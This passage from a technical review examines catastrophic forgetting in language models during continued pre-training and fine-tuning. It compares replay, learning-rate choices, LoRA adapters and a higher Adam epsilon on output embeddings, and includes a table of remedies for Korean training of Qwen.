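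None of these studies tracked individual concepts. Self-generated text could easily leave out rare ones. For example, 10 million tokens make about 39,000 passages of 256 tokens. If a concept occurs in one of every 100,000 passages that the model generates, it has about a two-thirds chance of never appearing in the replay. Its omission would barely change the average loss. Replaying other concepts might still benefit the rare one, as in the AntiLeak experiment, but that would need testing.

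### Is the model full, or just easy to disturb?

Replay doesn't always prevent forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* cites estimates that a transformer can store 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter. A model with 6 million parameters could therefore store 12 to 24 million bits (1.5 to 3 megabytes). The researchers trained models of this size on English text and then on Spanish. A model that had trained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, as long as it had the KL penalty, but a model that had trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could not. For the model trained on more tokens, a strong penalty preserved its English but kept it from reaching the target loss on Spanish, while a weak penalty let it learn Spanish but get worse at English.

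Among models of different sizes with the same initial loss, the larger ones forgot less. Replay had a larger effect than size. Some commercial models are trained on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter, though, so limited capacity could still be a practical problem for small models.

Another explanation for the same pattern concerns how sensitive a model is to changes in its weights. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, point to sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around the current weights. Near a minimum, moving the weights by a distance x in the steepest direction raises the loss by about

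½ · sharpness · x²

If the weights move by 0.1, the loss rises by 0.01 when the sharpness is 2 and by 0.1 when it is 20. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of initial pre-training, and earlier studies found that this moves the model into sharper regions. Rofin and colleagues argue that this is why heavily trained models forget more.

Both explanations could be right, but they differ on whether forgetting can be prevented. A model that has run out of capacity will lose some old knowledge however it is trained, whereas one that is only sensitive to weight changes can keep that knowledge if its weights move less. Training two models on the same number of tokens, one with a falling learning rate and one without, would help to distinguish the explanations. *Forgetting in Language Models* reports a related result in small models, which forgot less if their initial pre-training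 had used a high learning rate, even though they all had the same loss before the new training began.

**Lower learning rates better preserve a model's internal representations as well as its test scores.** Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models at a range of learning rates and compared them at the same loss on the new data. Models trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their hidden states had rotated further from those of the original model. In Gemma 3, sparse autoencoder features also drifted more at higher rates. These internal changes are closer to evidence about concepts than an average loss is, though the study didn't test whether the models still knew particular facts.

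A low learning rate slows learning. In the English and Spanish experiments, once the rate was low enough, dividing it by ten made the model take about ten times as many steps to reach the same loss. If the number of steps is fixed, the model learns less. Han and colleagues cut the learning rate for Qwen from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ while keeping the Korean text at 40 million tokens. This prevented 98.8% of the forgetting but also 53.8% of the learning. With replay, the small English and Spanish models could train at a high rate and still forget little, which saved computing time overall.

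Learning rates can also distort comparisons between methods. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) shows that fine-tuning runs with similar gains on a new task can cause very different amounts of forgetting, depending on the learning rate and batch size. These distortions have been a particular problem in research on low-rank adapters.

### Do low-rank adapters forget less?

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to each chosen matrix:

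W_new = W_old + γ · A · B

Here γ is a fixed scaling factor, A has only r columns, and B has only r rows. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and r = 16, the adapter has 131,072 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. Researchers hope that limiting how the weights can change will also reduce forgetting.

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared full training with LoRA adapters in continual pre-training of Llama 2 7B, using up to 20 billion tokens. After training on Python code, the fully trained model scored 0.263 on a programming test and 0.545 on general benchmarks, while the best adapter (r = 256) scored 0.224 and 0.617. The adapter had therefore learned less and forgotten less, as the title says. After training on mathematical web pages, the adapter again learned less, scoring 0.203 on a mathematics test compared with 0.293 for full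 training, but the two methods had almost the same general scores.

*Forgetting in Language Models* reports the reverse for its 205-million-parameter model, in which LoRA learned less mathematics and forgot more. But every method used the same low learning rate, and adapters often need a higher one. In the Korean experiments with Qwen, for instance, the adapter's best rate was ten times that of full training. The result is therefore evidence against LoRA only at that learning rate.

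Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, explain much of the disagreement. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small and Llama 2 7B at many learning rates and plotted forgetting against learning for every checkpoint. LoRA forgot less than full training when they compared each method at the learning rate where it learned most, as Biderman and colleagues had found. But full training had the advantage when they included all the learning rates. For every LoRA checkpoint in GPT-2 Small, some full-training checkpoint had learned at least as much and forgotten less. This held only when full training used the same optimiser as the initial pre-training.

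Other fine-tuning studies also found that whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning depends on the setting. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA usually forgets less, even when both methods fit the new data equally well, but forgets more at high learning rates. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), the two methods forgot about the same amount. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) derives a possible reason from a simplified network. In that network, an adapter protects old features only if the units haven't yet specialised in the old task. Once they have, the adapter reuses them and causes as much forgetting as full training.

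Han and colleagues found that forgetting also depends on whether the adapter can change the output embeddings. By default, it can't. When they allowed it to in Qwen, Korean training raised the loss on old text by 2.82 instead of 0.12, a 23-fold difference. In TinyLlama, the difference was 16-fold. The adapter's low rank also limited forgetting. When the researchers trained all of TinyLlama except the output embeddings at the adapter's high learning rate, the loss on old text rose by 5.13, compared with 0.06 for the adapter.

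All of these comparisons used average loss or broad benchmarks, so they don't show whether adapters preserve individual concepts. In the two continual pre-training experiments with Llama 2, no adapter matched full training at learning the new data.

### A brake on the output embeddings

Much of the forgetting after Korean training involves the output embeddings of tokens absent from the Korean data, so Han and colleagues looked for a way to slow changes to those embeddings without freezing anything else. They raised ε, the small constant in Adam's step formula, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings only. This shortens steps most for weights with small gradients.

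An output-embedding weight with a typical gradient of 5 × 10⁻⁸ now moves by 0.0005 times the learning rate at each step, instead of 0.83 times. A weight with a gradient of 10⁻⁵, which is more likely for a common Korean token, still moves by 0.09 times the learning rate. The change requires no old data, list of rare tokens or extra computing time.

The team tested the remedy on eight models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained on 40 million tokens of Korean. In the seven stable settings, it prevented 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting, and the models learned Korean at least as well as they did without it. The eighth model, Pythia 160M, collapsed at its best learning rate, and the remedy didn't help until the team lowered the rate.

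These figures come mostly from three runs per model. For Pythia 410M, the reduction was 43.8% with three runs but 32.7% with six, and with six runs the model learned 7.0% less Korean. Two of the six runs gained little from the change. Using the six-run result, the bottom of the range would be 32.7%.

Han and colleagues also tested general abilities under somewhat different conditions, training Pythia 6.9B on mathematical text with 1% replay and an ε of 10⁻⁵. The average score on five benchmarks fell by 3.21 points with ordinary training and by 0.52 points with the higher ε. Much of this difference comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which the model trained with the higher ε did better than the original model. On the other four benchmarks, the average fell by 3.75 points with ordinary training and by 1.69 points with the higher ε, so the higher ε prevented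 about 55% of the loss on those four, compared with 84% on all five.

The remedy works best when the new text has a different vocabulary. It prevented only 6–15% of forgetting in three models trained on English instructions. Raising ε for the rest of the network prevented about a third of forgetting in each of the two models tested. Qwen still learned about as much with this change, but Pythia 1.4B learned 6.7% less.

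For Qwen and Korean, the researchers also compared their method with several others that need no old data:

| Remedy | Forgetting prevented | Change in Korean learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher ε for output embeddings | 69.5% | +0.4% |
| Strong pull towards the original weights | 64.3% | −15.4% |
| KL penalty on the new text (weakest setting) | 96.5% | −95.3% |
| Learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 98.8% | −53.8% |
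| LoRA with r = 16 | 12.0% | −27.1% |

The table reports loss on English text and code, which may undervalue some of these methods. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pulling the weights towards their original values didn't stop a small model from dropping half the spellings of an artificial language. But it could preserve the model's internal representations of those spellings, which otherwise faded during long training. Ordinary weight decay could make them fade faster. A method can thus protect stored knowledge without preserving the model's outputs, and a test based only on loss would miss this benefit.

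The higher ε keeps English words probable, but nobody has tested whether it preserves what a model knows about particular concepts. Raising ε during the biography stage of the FICO experiments would test this, and would also show how much of the forgetting degree comes from a general fall in the probability of words such as "cave".

Developers who have some old data can combine replay with a higher ε. In Qwen, 1% replay prevented 27.7% of forgetting, the higher ε prevented 69.5%, and both together prevented 79.8%. In OLMo 2 1B, the figures were 38.4%, 42.9% and 74.4%. The combined figure for OLMo is higher than the roughly 65% expected if each method prevented the same share of the forgetting left by the other.
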